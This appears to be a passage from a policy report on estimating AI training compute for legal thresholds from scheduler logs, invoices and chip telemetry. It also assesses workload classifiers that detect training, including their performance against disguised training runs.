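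The most familiar chip reading is "GPU utilization", the share of time that at least one program was running on the chip. In both Acme clusters the median GPU utilization was at least 97%, but typically only about 40% of the chips' processing blocks were active. A regulator who mistook 97% for the share of peak speed could overestimate compute by a factor of two or more. Slurm can store a utilization figure with each job record if the operator turns on GPU tracking, but Robertson (2024), in *Tracking GPU utilization with sacct*, asked the mailing list what the numbers meant because he could not find their units in the documentation.

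A true share of peak speed is more useful, but only if the operator states which peak it used. Konishi and colleagues measured 36% to 41% of peak when they ran a standard language-model training benchmark on their 800-chip cluster. They used the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The European Commission uses the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, which is half that. Measured against the Commission's figure, the same work would reach 72% to 82% of peak.

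Averaging chip readings over a whole job can also mislead, because the average includes the minutes when the program is still loading. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a tool that helps users of a Harvard cluster choose hardware for running trained models. In its measurements, counting only the time when the model was answering requests raised the average activity of the processing blocks from 21% to 51%, and the average power draw from 132 to 189 watts. Loading would distort the averages much less in a training run that lasts for weeks, because it takes up a tiny part of the run.

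**Network counters.** During training, chips on different machines constantly exchange results, so heavy traffic between machines suggests that they are working on one task. Counters on each machine's network ports measure this traffic, and an analyst can match them to a job using the job's list of machines. Konishi and colleagues did this for two jobs. On the busiest machine of a 64-machine job, all eight ports peaked at about 22.6 gigabytes per second. In a 32-machine job, six ports reached about 18.9 and two stayed near 8.

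Counters on the network switches were less helpful because they combine the traffic of every job that passes through the switch. During the 32-machine job, a smaller job using the same switches inflated the total. Training traffic also travels in bursts, which once-a-minute readings smooth out. At Acme, the Slurm cluster's network cards were idle more than 60% of the time even though pretraining used most of that cluster's chip-hours, so quiet spells on the network are normal during training.

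Operators can measure power at the chip, the server, and the meter for the whole building. At Acme, the chips accounted for about two thirds of a GPU server's power. An idle A100 drew about 60 watts, against a rated 400 watts under load, so 1,000 of them would draw about 340 kilowatts more when busy. That difference would stand out on the electricity meter of a small building that contained little else, but at a 100-megawatt site it is about 0.3% of the total and would probably go unnoticed.

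Cooling logs follow power use because the chips turn electricity into heat. The temperature of Acme's server room rose by about 5°C while the laboratory was training models with 7 billion parameters, and the chips began to overheat and fail. Most of those failures came in July 2023, the hottest month on record at the time, so the weather may have contributed. Facility logs can show that a building was busy at a certain time, but not which job was responsible. Slurm can store each job's energy use, though SchedMD warns that the figure is accurate only if the job had its machines to itself.

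Records made by people can also help explain gaps and restarts. Konishi and colleagues counted 21 faults on their cluster over three months, based on user reports and monitoring. They did not try to calculate how long repairs took because the incident records were Slack messages with imprecise times.

**Retention.** Telemetry takes up far more space than job records. At one reading every 15 seconds, each chip produces 5,760 readings a day for every quantity measured. For Acme's 4,704 chips, that is about 27 million a day, or 5 billion over six months. Prometheus deletes data after 15 days by default. With that setting, the invented developer's readings from 1 June would be gone before its run ended on 20 June. Operators can keep readings for longer, as the laboratory did, and some store hourly or daily averages after the detailed data expires. Facility logs have no common default, so the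 building's owner or operator decides how long to keep them.

A few sites solve the problem by adding a summary of the telemetry to the job record, which is kept longer. At Harvard, a program called jobstats writes this summary into a comment field in Slurm, and Balamurugan and Bush found one on roughly 92% of jobs. This would be an easy practice for regulators to encourage, and a useful one because it links the hours a job held its chips to some measure of what the chips were doing.

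### What published logs have revealed

Several operators have published their logs or studies of them, mostly to help engineers design better schedulers. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* compares Acme's logs with those of three older data centers.

| Data center | Period | Jobs | Chips | Average chips per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Philly | 3 months, 2017 | 113,000 | 2,490 | 1.9 |
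| SenseTime, Helios | 6 months, 2020 | 3.36 million | 6,416 | 3.7 |
| Alibaba, PAI | 2 months, 2020 | 1.26 million | 6,742 | 0.7 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Acme | 6 months, 2023 | 1.09 million | 4,704 | 6.3 |

Acme was the only one of the four devoted to large language models. Its logs run from March to August 2023 and include 664,000 GPU jobs on Seren and 20,000 on Kalos. The rest of its 1.09 million jobs used only CPUs.

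The median GPU job on both of Acme's clusters lasted two minutes. The great majority of jobs were evaluations, which test a partly trained model on a set of questions, but a small number of pretraining jobs used nearly all of the compute. Konishi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted jobs on the Japanese cluster by size.

| Cluster | Kind of job | Share of jobs | Share of chip-hours |
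|---|---|---|---|
| Acme, Kalos | Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Acme, Kalos | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Acme, Seren | Pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| SAKURAONE | 17 machines or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE | One machine | 76.9% | 1.8% |

On the Kalos cluster, about 640 of the 20,000 GPU jobs accounted for 94% of the chip-hours. On Seren, about 6,000 of 664,000 accounted for almost 70%. This concentration would make an inspector's work much easier, because they could sort the records by chip-hours and examine only the top few percent. The pattern may not hold on clusters that do other work. At Alibaba's data center, which also served finished models to users, single-chip jobs took more than 68% of the chip-hours.

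A job's duration is a poorer guide than its size. Fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day on either Acme cluster, because hardware failures kept interrupting the long runs. An inspector who searched for jobs lasting several weeks could miss a model that had trained for months across many short jobs.

The inspector would need more than the scheduler's records to join the pieces together, because Slurm has no field for the training step at which a job began or ended. For two of its largest models, with 104 billion and 123 billion parameters, the laboratory reconstructed the history of each run from the training program's own logs. These recorded the steps at which each job began and ended, which showed when one job continued from another and how much progress each failure had destroyed.

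The laboratory could also identify the purpose of most jobs from the division that submitted them and from details such as the job's name. The data did not cover serving finished models to users, which the laboratory did on a separate cluster. An outsider with the same records but no knowledge of the laboratory's divisions or naming habits would have found it harder to classify the jobs. A company that wanted to mislead could also give its jobs false names.

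Konishi and colleagues had even more inside knowledge. One project had their 800 chips to itself and used them to adapt two existing models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to medical work in Japanese. From mid-January to early March 2025 the project regularly submitted jobs of 17 to 32 machines, and from mid-February it ran more jobs of 3 to 16. Konishi and colleagues interpret this as a move from further pretraining to fine-tuning. They knew the project's schedule, but a regulator who saw only the change in job sizes could explain it in other ways, such as a series of smaller experiments.

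Balamurugan and Bush had no such context when they collected 500,000 Slurm job records from all users of the Harvard cluster, hoping to learn how fast different hardware runs language models. They needed to identify jobs that used vLLM, a common program for serving these models, but found only 903 (0.18%) that looked like vLLM jobs. They concluded that the records show how a GPU was used but not what was running on it.

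Nobody knows how many jobs served models, so the 903 should not be read as an estimate of that total, and nobody can say how many the search missed. To protect users' privacy, the researchers replaced user names with codes and did not read job scripts, which would probably have named the program in many cases. An inspector with legal authority might be able to read the scripts, if the operator had saved them.

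Recognizing a particular program is also harder than finding a large training run. About 81% of the demand on the Harvard cluster was for a single H100 or a single A100, and a one-chip job could be almost anything. A job that holds a thousand chips for eleven days has far fewer possible explanations, though it could still be large-scale inference or a scientific simulation instead of training. Researchers have trained classifiers on telemetry to distinguish such cases.

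All three operators opened their own databases, chose what to study and had no reason to disguise a training run or edit a log. Even so, the Harvard researchers could not identify most of the work on their own institution's cluster from its job records.

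## How is training compute estimated from these records?

The legal thresholds are set in FLOP, while cloud bills and job records give chip-hours. To estimate FLOP, chip-hours are multiplied by the chip's peak speed, which chipmakers publish, and by its utilization, which is harder to find out and usually causes most of the uncertainty in the result.

### The formula

The European Commission gives the calculation in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines:

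C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilization. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so it can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At 50% utilization, it performs half that.

Developers often change the number of chips during a run. The Commission tells them to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results. Job records suit this rule because each one covers a fixed set of chips from a start time to an end time. For a cluster with several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

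### A ceiling and an estimate

A bill gives N and L but not U. Setting U to 100% gives the most computation the chips could have done in that time. Estimating how much they actually did requires a measured U. Heim and colleagues call the first figure the theoretical compute budget and the second the empirical compute budget.

Counters inside the chip record how many instructions it executed, though reading them may take a tool from the chipmaker. The traffic to and from the chip's memory also gives an idea of how much it calculated. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to computing speed, so an analyst would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

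The figures can differ widely, as in the hypothetical developer's June training run on H100s. Suppose chip counters measured 40% utilization during the main job.

| Evidence | Chip-hours | Utilization | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice for a reserved block | 720,000 | 100% (ceiling) | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| On-demand invoice | 480,000 | 100% (ceiling) | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Job records, all jobs | 437,440 | 100% (ceiling) | 1.6 × 10^24 |
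| Job records, main job only | 433,920 | 100% (ceiling) | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Main job plus chip counters | 433,920 | 40% | 6.2 × 10^23 |

The job records lower the ceiling on estimated compute by about 10% if the developer rented on demand, and by 40% if it reserved a block. The chip counters then lower the estimate by another 60%.

A regulator might not need the counters, though. The highest ceiling in the table is about a quarter of 10^25, so the invoice alone shows that this run did not reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At the other end, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put utilization in language-model training at 20% to 60%. Even at 20%, the main job would come to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. (Lennart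 Heim is an author of both this study and *Governing Through the Cloud*, so the two are not independent.)

The same reasoning works for any number of chips. This table shows how many H100-hours a developer would need to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | At peak speed | At 50% | At 34% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | 56,000 | 83,000 | 140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 5.6 million | 8.3 million | 14 million |
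| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 56 million | 83 million | 140 million |

At the speeds assumed here, a company could not have reached 10^25 FLOP with 2 million H100-hours, but it almost certainly did if it used 15 million to train one model. Between 2.8 million and 14 million H100-hours, whether it reached 10^25 FLOP depends on utilization and can't be determined from a bill.

Heim and colleagues describe the theoretical budget as an upper limit, but their method for calculating it from billing data includes an assumed average utilization. The result is not an upper limit, because the real utilization may have been higher. For example, a customer whose hours come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP at an assumed 34% utilization would have passed 10^25 FLOP if it had achieved 50%. Peak speed is therefore the safer choice for screening customers.

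### The Commission's two methods

The formula above is what the Commission calls the hardware-based approach. The Commission also describes an architecture-based approach, which counts the calculations the model required and needs no machine records.

The compute a developer has to count depends on the threshold. The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributed to parameter updates, so a developer could have two correct totals for the same model.

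The architecture-based approach follows from how a language model learns. The model processes each token in a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Erben and colleagues explain that the forward pass costs about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. Training therefore takes roughly six operations for every parameter and every token:

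C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting a token each time the model sees it. One model in the Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The Commission puts its training compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An estimate that counted the dataset only once would be less than 1% of that.

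P includes only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in mixture-of-experts models is only part of the total. If such a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, putting the full number into the formula would overstate its training compute tenfold.

The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, so the gap could be wider for a model trained mostly on them.

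The architecture-based approach is probably more accurate for a developer that knows its own model. But a cloud provider or regulator usually knows neither P nor D, and developers may treat both as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based approach for regulation partly for this reason, and also because it is simple and works for any training technique. However, it measures everything the chips did, so it cannot separate the techniques that count from those that don't.

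A developer's estimate may fall outside the Commission's 30% margin if it uses a typical utilization from the literature. If the developer assumes 50% and the true figure is 34%, the true total is 32% below the reported total.

### Two published figures, recalculated

The Commission illustrates the hardware-based approach with a language model that it calls Model H. The model has one billion parameters and, according to its published description, took 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission gives its training compute as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which anyone can check:

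1. 370,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
2. Multiplying by 989 trillion FLOP per second gives a ceiling of 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP.
3. At 50% utilization, the total is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The published figure implies utilization of about 49%, so the Commission probably used 50% and rounded the result down. It took the 50% from an earlier example, an image model trained on a different chip, and did not measure utilization for either model. At the 34% that Heim and colleagues use, the same 370,000 hours come to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

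The Commission's other formula also gives an odd result for Model H. A model with one billion parameters would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the largest count among the other language models in the annex is 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, Model H would have used about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies utilization of only 16%. The Commission gives no token count for Model H, so it may have processed 108 trillion. Alternatively, utilization may have been far below 50%, or the 370,000 hours may have included work other than updating this model's parameters. The hours alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

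Heim and colleagues give another worked figure in a footnote. To reach the 10^26 operations in the American executive order, they write, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. The formula gives a higher total:

60,000 chips × 7.78 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.34 = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At 34% utilization, 60,000 H100s would perform more than 1.5 times the threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. They would reach the threshold in 57 days, and about 38,000 H100s would reach it in 90. The footnote would be right if utilization were about 22%. The error does not affect the argument of *Governing Through the Cloud*, but it would matter if a cloud provider looked more closely only at customers with at least 60,000 chips, because a customer with 40,000 could cross the threshold in 90 days without closer inspection.

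### Checking one method against the other

Comparing two estimates that use different information can expose a mistake in either. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two.

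Two estimates that differ by a factor of two cannot both be within the EU rule's 30% margin. Suppose the hardware method gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the architecture method gives 8 × 10^24. With a 30% margin, the first covers totals from 1.12 × 10^25 to 2.08 × 10^25, and the second covers 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. These ranges do not overlap, and the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

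Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a kind of average that gives more weight to the smaller number. The choice of average can determine whether the result exceeds the threshold. For estimates of 1.5 × 10^25 and 7.5 × 10^24, the ordinary average of 1.13 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the harmonic mean of exactly 10^25 is not. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and leaves the choice of method to the developer.

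One proposal is for a regulator to treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that a developer broke the rules. That would catch gross errors, but because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, a developer that reported half its compute might not stand out.

The comparison has another weakness, which comes from how developers often calculate utilization. They take the number of tokens that the model processed per second and divide it by the number that the chips could have processed at peak speed. In symbols, this is

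U = (6 × P × D) ÷ (N × L × H)

When a developer puts that U into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D. The two methods then agree whatever the records contain, so a real check needs a utilization figure from another source, such as the chips' own counters.

### Idle chips and misleading readings

A scheduler log excludes the hours when the chips were not assigned to a job, but utilization measurements are needed to identify the time when chips sat idle during a job.

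A common mistake is to combine hours and utilization that cover different periods. The invented developer's 40% utilization applies only to the hours when the main job was running. Using it with the 720,000 hours on the reserved-block invoice gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 66% too high. An average that included the idle hours would be lower and would give the right answer with the invoice hours, but it would give too low an estimate with the hours in the job records.

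The Commission's annex describes U only as the average "GPU utilisation". The formula works only if U means the share of peak speed that the GPUs achieve, not the monitoring reading of the same name. Using the Shanghai laboratory's reading of 97%, the estimate for Model H would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the Commission's figure. Confusing the two measures almost always overstates compute, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a large run.

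A scheduler log does not correct this. Erben and colleagues add that the reading cannot separate two programs that share a chip, though they think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs.

Chip counters avoid these problems but can still overstate the figure the Commission wants. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The counters include this repeated work, but the Commission lets developers leave it out. Partly for this reason, Heim and colleagues treat even measured compute as an upper limit on the compute used for a particular task.

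### Failed jobs and number formats

When a job crashes, the developer has to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, which adds to the run's total compute. If the invented developer saved a checkpoint every hour, a crash would waste at most 960 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the run. Erben and colleagues report that chips failed every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, and that this lowered utilization by only about 1%.

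Missing records cause much larger errors. An estimate without the 172,800 chip-hours that Slurm's default search omits would be 40% too low, well outside the Commission's margin. A scheduler log largely removes this source of error if the analyst retrieves every record of every restart. An invoice avoids it entirely because the provider bills for chip time whether or not the job succeeds.

The volume of records becomes a problem on the largest clusters. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run instead of logs for each chip. Averages would save a great deal of work but make it harder to notice a missing job.

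An estimate can double or halve depending on the number format, because an H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a developer that trains in 8-bit can accumulate FLOP faster on the same chips.

The number format affects the ceiling. If Model H had trained entirely in 8-bit numbers, its 370,000 hours could have produced up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the H100-hours needed to reach 10^25 at peak speed would fall from 2.8 million to 1.4 million. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 16-bit training was the industry standard, at least publicly, and that 8-bit training was showing promise. They recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format if there is any doubt about which was used, and accept that this may overestimate the total.

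For an estimate based on measured use, the number format matters only if H and U refer to different peaks. The Japanese cluster's utilization is a share of the 8-bit peak, so multiplying it by the 16-bit peak would give half the real speed. A scheduler log may list the type of chip but not the number format, so it can't show which peak applies.

### Which jobs belong to the model

Even with perfect measurements, an analyst would still have to decide which jobs to count. This is partly a legal question, and experts disagree. Erben and colleagues wanted to count only compute that updates the model's parameters or produces training signals specific to that model, which is narrower than the Commission's rule.

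| Computation | Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Does not count |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Usually does not count |
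| Testing the model | Need not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Does not count |

Suppose the invented developer had spent 150,000 chip-hours in May generating private training text. The Commission's rule would raise the model's total from 433,920 to 583,920 chip-hours, an increase of 35%. The total would not change under Erben and colleagues' proposal.

The gap could be much wider when a developer builds a model out of existing ones. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25. The Commission says developers should include the compute used to train the combined weights, which suggests a total of 10^26. The developer's own job records would not give either figure if other companies had trained some of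 the ten.

A scheduler log helps more here than a bill because it separates one job from another. An outsider who could not recognize the 400 short tests in the June records would misestimate the total by less than 0.4%. Missing the May job's connection to the June run would cause a much larger error. The May job's record would show who ran it and on how many chips, but not that its output became training data for the June run.

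The scheduler's log also can't show how a single job's compute was split between different kinds of work. If a program trains the model and tests it on the same chips, the log records one start time, one end time and one total. Erben and colleagues warn that developers might have to run training and testing on separate hardware to measure them separately, which could slow training. For that reason, they advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques from the count. But the Commission excluded several, so a developer that wants to subtract them will need the training program's own logs as well as the scheduler's.

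## Can the records show what the chips were used for?

When the training program's own logs are unavailable, workload classification infers a job's purpose from its size, duration and telemetry. In a recent test, a classifier distinguished training from other work about 98% of the time, but the test used no more than eight chips at once. Even a correct classification may not show whether the work counts towards a legal threshold.

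### What size and duration suggest

The simplest method needs only billing data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. If a provider also considered the length of the rental, it could rule out large training runs for almost all of its customers.

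A cluster's size is weaker evidence of what it was used for when the company also serves models to large numbers of users. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 150 megawatts of power that can run either training or inference. Meta planned the power supply around pre-training because it uses the most accelerators per job and makes the heaviest demands on the site.

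The size of a single job is better evidence of what the chips were used for than the size of the cluster. A service for users usually runs many independent copies of a model, each on a small number of chips, whereas a pre-training job can use thousands of chips for one task.

### What network, power and memory patterns add

In large-scale training, the chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange results, the program adjusts the model's parameters, and the cycle repeats, often every few seconds. Copies of a model that answer users' questions don't synchronize with one another in this way.

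The rhythm is visible in network records. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, used data from the switches of a training platform run by Huawei Cloud. The data covered the sender, receiver, size and timing of each transfer, but not its contents. Their software worked as follows:

1. It put any two chips that exchanged data into the same group.
2. It merged groups that occupied exactly the same machines, because chips inside one machine can communicate without using the switches.
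3. It looked for the pauses between bursts of traffic, which separate one training step from the next.

The software identified 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic on 2,880 chips, and the tenants confirmed the result. For a job on 1,024 chips, it reconstructed the timing to within 0.3% of the training program's records.

This would help a cloud provider whose tenants run their own schedulers, because the provider cannot read the tenants' job records but can see from its switches which rented machines are working together. However, the platform existed for training, so Jiang and colleagues did not need to distinguish training from other work. Chips running a weather simulation together also exchange data, so the first two steps would group them the same way.

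Power use can show the same rhythm. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power use of large training clusters may drop by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second at the end of a training step, and a step ends every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs, and its total power use changes slowly over minutes or hours.

A regulator might still find no such swings in the records of a site that was training a model. A meter that stores one reading every 15 seconds or every minute is too slow to capture them. Operators also have good reasons to remove the swings, which strain the electricity supply, so they could erase this sign of training without meaning to hide anything. *EasyRider* proposes a way to reduce the swings.

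Training and inference often differ in how much calculation they do for each byte they read from memory, but a single reading of this ratio cannot separate them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured the ratio on an H100 in 286 configurations that were not training. In 101 of them, or 35%, it fell within the range for training. The closest match came when a language model was reading a prompt before answering it. Rahman and Tajdari therefore turned to how several readings change over time.

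### How researchers train a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "training" or "inference", to a recording of telemetry. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They run programs whose purpose they know, record the telemetry and label each recording.
2. They reduce each recording to summary numbers, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals.
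3. They give the numbers and labels to a learning algorithm. A random forest, for example, builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and combines their answers.
4. They test the classifier on recordings that they kept out of step 3.

The result depends heavily on the examples in the first step. A classifier can only choose among the labels it was given, and it may do badly on kinds of work missing from the examples.

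*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) is an early public collection of such recordings from a computing center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It contains records of more than a million jobs, with GPU readings every tenth of a second. The GPU part of the cluster had 224 machines, each with two Nvidia V100 chips.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses 3,430 jobs that the researchers ran and labeled themselves, covering 26 types of neural network from ten families. The best classifier identified the type correctly 93% of the time from one minute of data on seven GPU measurements. Accuracy was lower for the first minute of a job, possibly because programs load their data in much the same way whatever model they will train.

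Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the figure to just over 95% by summarizing the whole job instead of one minute of it. All 3,430 jobs were training jobs, so the result shows how well the classifier told one kind of network from another, but not whether it could tell training from inference.

The figure may also be too high. Many jobs used several chips, which produced 19,481 recordings, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided these at random between training and testing without keeping each job's recordings together. If so, the classifier could have been tested on recordings nearly identical to ones it had trained on, taken from other chips in the same job.

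Heim and colleagues give three reasons why results like this may not carry over to clusters that train the most advanced models. Researchers mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than what a provider would see from real customers. The experiments covered few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

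*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliably classifying workloads from providers' existing data as an unsolved problem. It noted that any method would have to cope with changes in hardware, software and algorithms, and with customers who try to mislead it.

### A test of training against other work

Rahman and Tajdari, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Virginia, worked on both problems. They recorded nine basic readings once a second, all of which Nvidia's standard management software provides with almost no slowdown: GPU utilization in the loose sense, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's link to the rest of the machine.

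They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They split the recordings into 30-second windows, reduced each window to 166 numbers and trained a random forest of 400 trees.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
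|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows with the right label |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the classifier labeled as training |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of windows labeled as training that really were |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of non-training windows that the classifier wrongly labeled as training |

Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from one run together when they split the data, which avoids the likely weakness in the MIT test. The classifier could still have learned from other runs of the same program. In a harder test, limited to ordinary, undisguised work, they left out one program at a time, and the classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on the omitted program.

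The classifier also worked on hardware that was not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, and accuracy was above 99% whichever model was left out. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was much less accurate on data-center chips, often below 50%. A provider would therefore want training examples from a range of similar hardware.

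**Disguised work.** Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs by altering their programs to look like something else. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it on the results. Once the classifier had examples of a kind of disguise, it caught every new test run that used that kind. A regulator can't count on having examples, so the more useful test left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data.

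Average detection in that test was 92%, but it was below 90% for five of the 20 families. The lowest rate, 43%, was for one of two families designed by an evader who could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. The rate for the other was 87%, higher than the 59% for a disguise from the first round that didn't require such access. Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with that access a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's software. The disguises also slowed training, which would matter more to a company training a very large model than to one running a small experiment.

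All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say this would require protection in the hardware if the operator has something to hide.

The experiment used about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes per run. The invented developer's June run used 437,440 chip-hours, more than 3,700 times as much. No test used more than eight GPUs or one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The runs were too short to show what telemetry looks like over weeks of checkpoints, failures and restarts.

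Larger jobs might be easier to recognize. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when it had no examples of that disguise. Rahman and Tajdari think the traffic between chips makes training recognizable. They expect the same to hold across many machines but have not tested it. They also did not test inference for many users at once. This is a serious gap because such inference is the work other than training most likely to occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Their data come only from Nvidia chips released since 2020, so the results cannot be assumed to hold for Google's TPUs or Huawei's accelerators.

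### Why training leaves a trace

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

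The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the program changes the model's parameters at the end of a training step. Memory speed probably limits this stage, so the chip calculates less and its power draw dips briefly. Inference has no such stage. Training requires the update, so a developer can disguise it but cannot leave it out.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier caught at least 99% of three types it had not been trained on, and 48% to 88% of a fourth. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised detection of the fourth type to at least 98%. They used only one GPU, and every training sample contained at least one complete update.

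Companies do not keep records like these. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, but that is still about 39,000 a second. The Shanghai laboratory's monitoring took one every 15 seconds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training and inference differ physically than that an ordinary monitoring database would show the difference.

### Why a low error rate can produce many false alarms

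At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the number of jobs the classifier wrongly flags depends on how many non-training jobs it examines. For example, a cloud provider's customers might run 100,000 jobs that are not training. If the classifier makes one decision per job and performs as it did in the test, it will wrongly flag about 3,060 of them.

The share of flagged jobs that are training depends on how common training is. If the customers also run 1,000 training jobs, the classifier will catch about 989, and 24% of flagged jobs will be training. With only 100 training jobs, the share falls to 3%. This share, called precision, was 97.4% in Rahman and Tajdari's test, largely because 62% of their runs were training. It could be far lower on a real cluster. At the Shanghai laboratory, for example, 93% of the GPU jobs on one cluster were evaluations of partly trained models.

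A regulator interested in large models could avoid most of these false alarms by filtering out small jobs first. If only 500 of the 100,000 non-training jobs held at least 256 chips for more than a day, the same error rate would produce about 15 false alarms, few enough to investigate individually. The error rate might rise, though, because the remaining jobs would be the large simulations and inference services that most resemble training.

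The calculation also treats a job as a single 30-second window, but a one-hour job contains 120 such windows. If errors occurred independently, a provider that flagged any job with at least one suspicious window would flag about 98% of innocent one-hour jobs. A provider that flagged a job only when most of its windows looked like training would flag almost none. Real errors are probably not independent, since a program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. A provider would have to measure the error rate for whole jobs, which Rahman and Tajdari do not report.

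Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to flag a job. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which doesn't want to accuse paying customers.

Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers with enough hardware to train an advanced model to declare what they are using it for. The provider would then compare the declaration with the telemetry and follow up if the two disagreed or the classifier's result was uncertain. This is probably the most practical use of a classifier with a known error rate, since the provider would ask the customer about a mismatch rather than make an accusation.

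### What stays hidden without the customer's code

Even with a perfect classifier, a regulator would lack several facts that the law depends on. Telemetry does not identify which model a job trained. The MIT classifier could identify the type of network, but only from the 26 types it was trained to recognize.

A provider that hands over detailed telemetry might also reveal some of its customer's trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they do not include code, data or model parameters, but the MIT results show that similar readings can reveal a model's general design to someone with the right examples. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered more of the design from physical signals.

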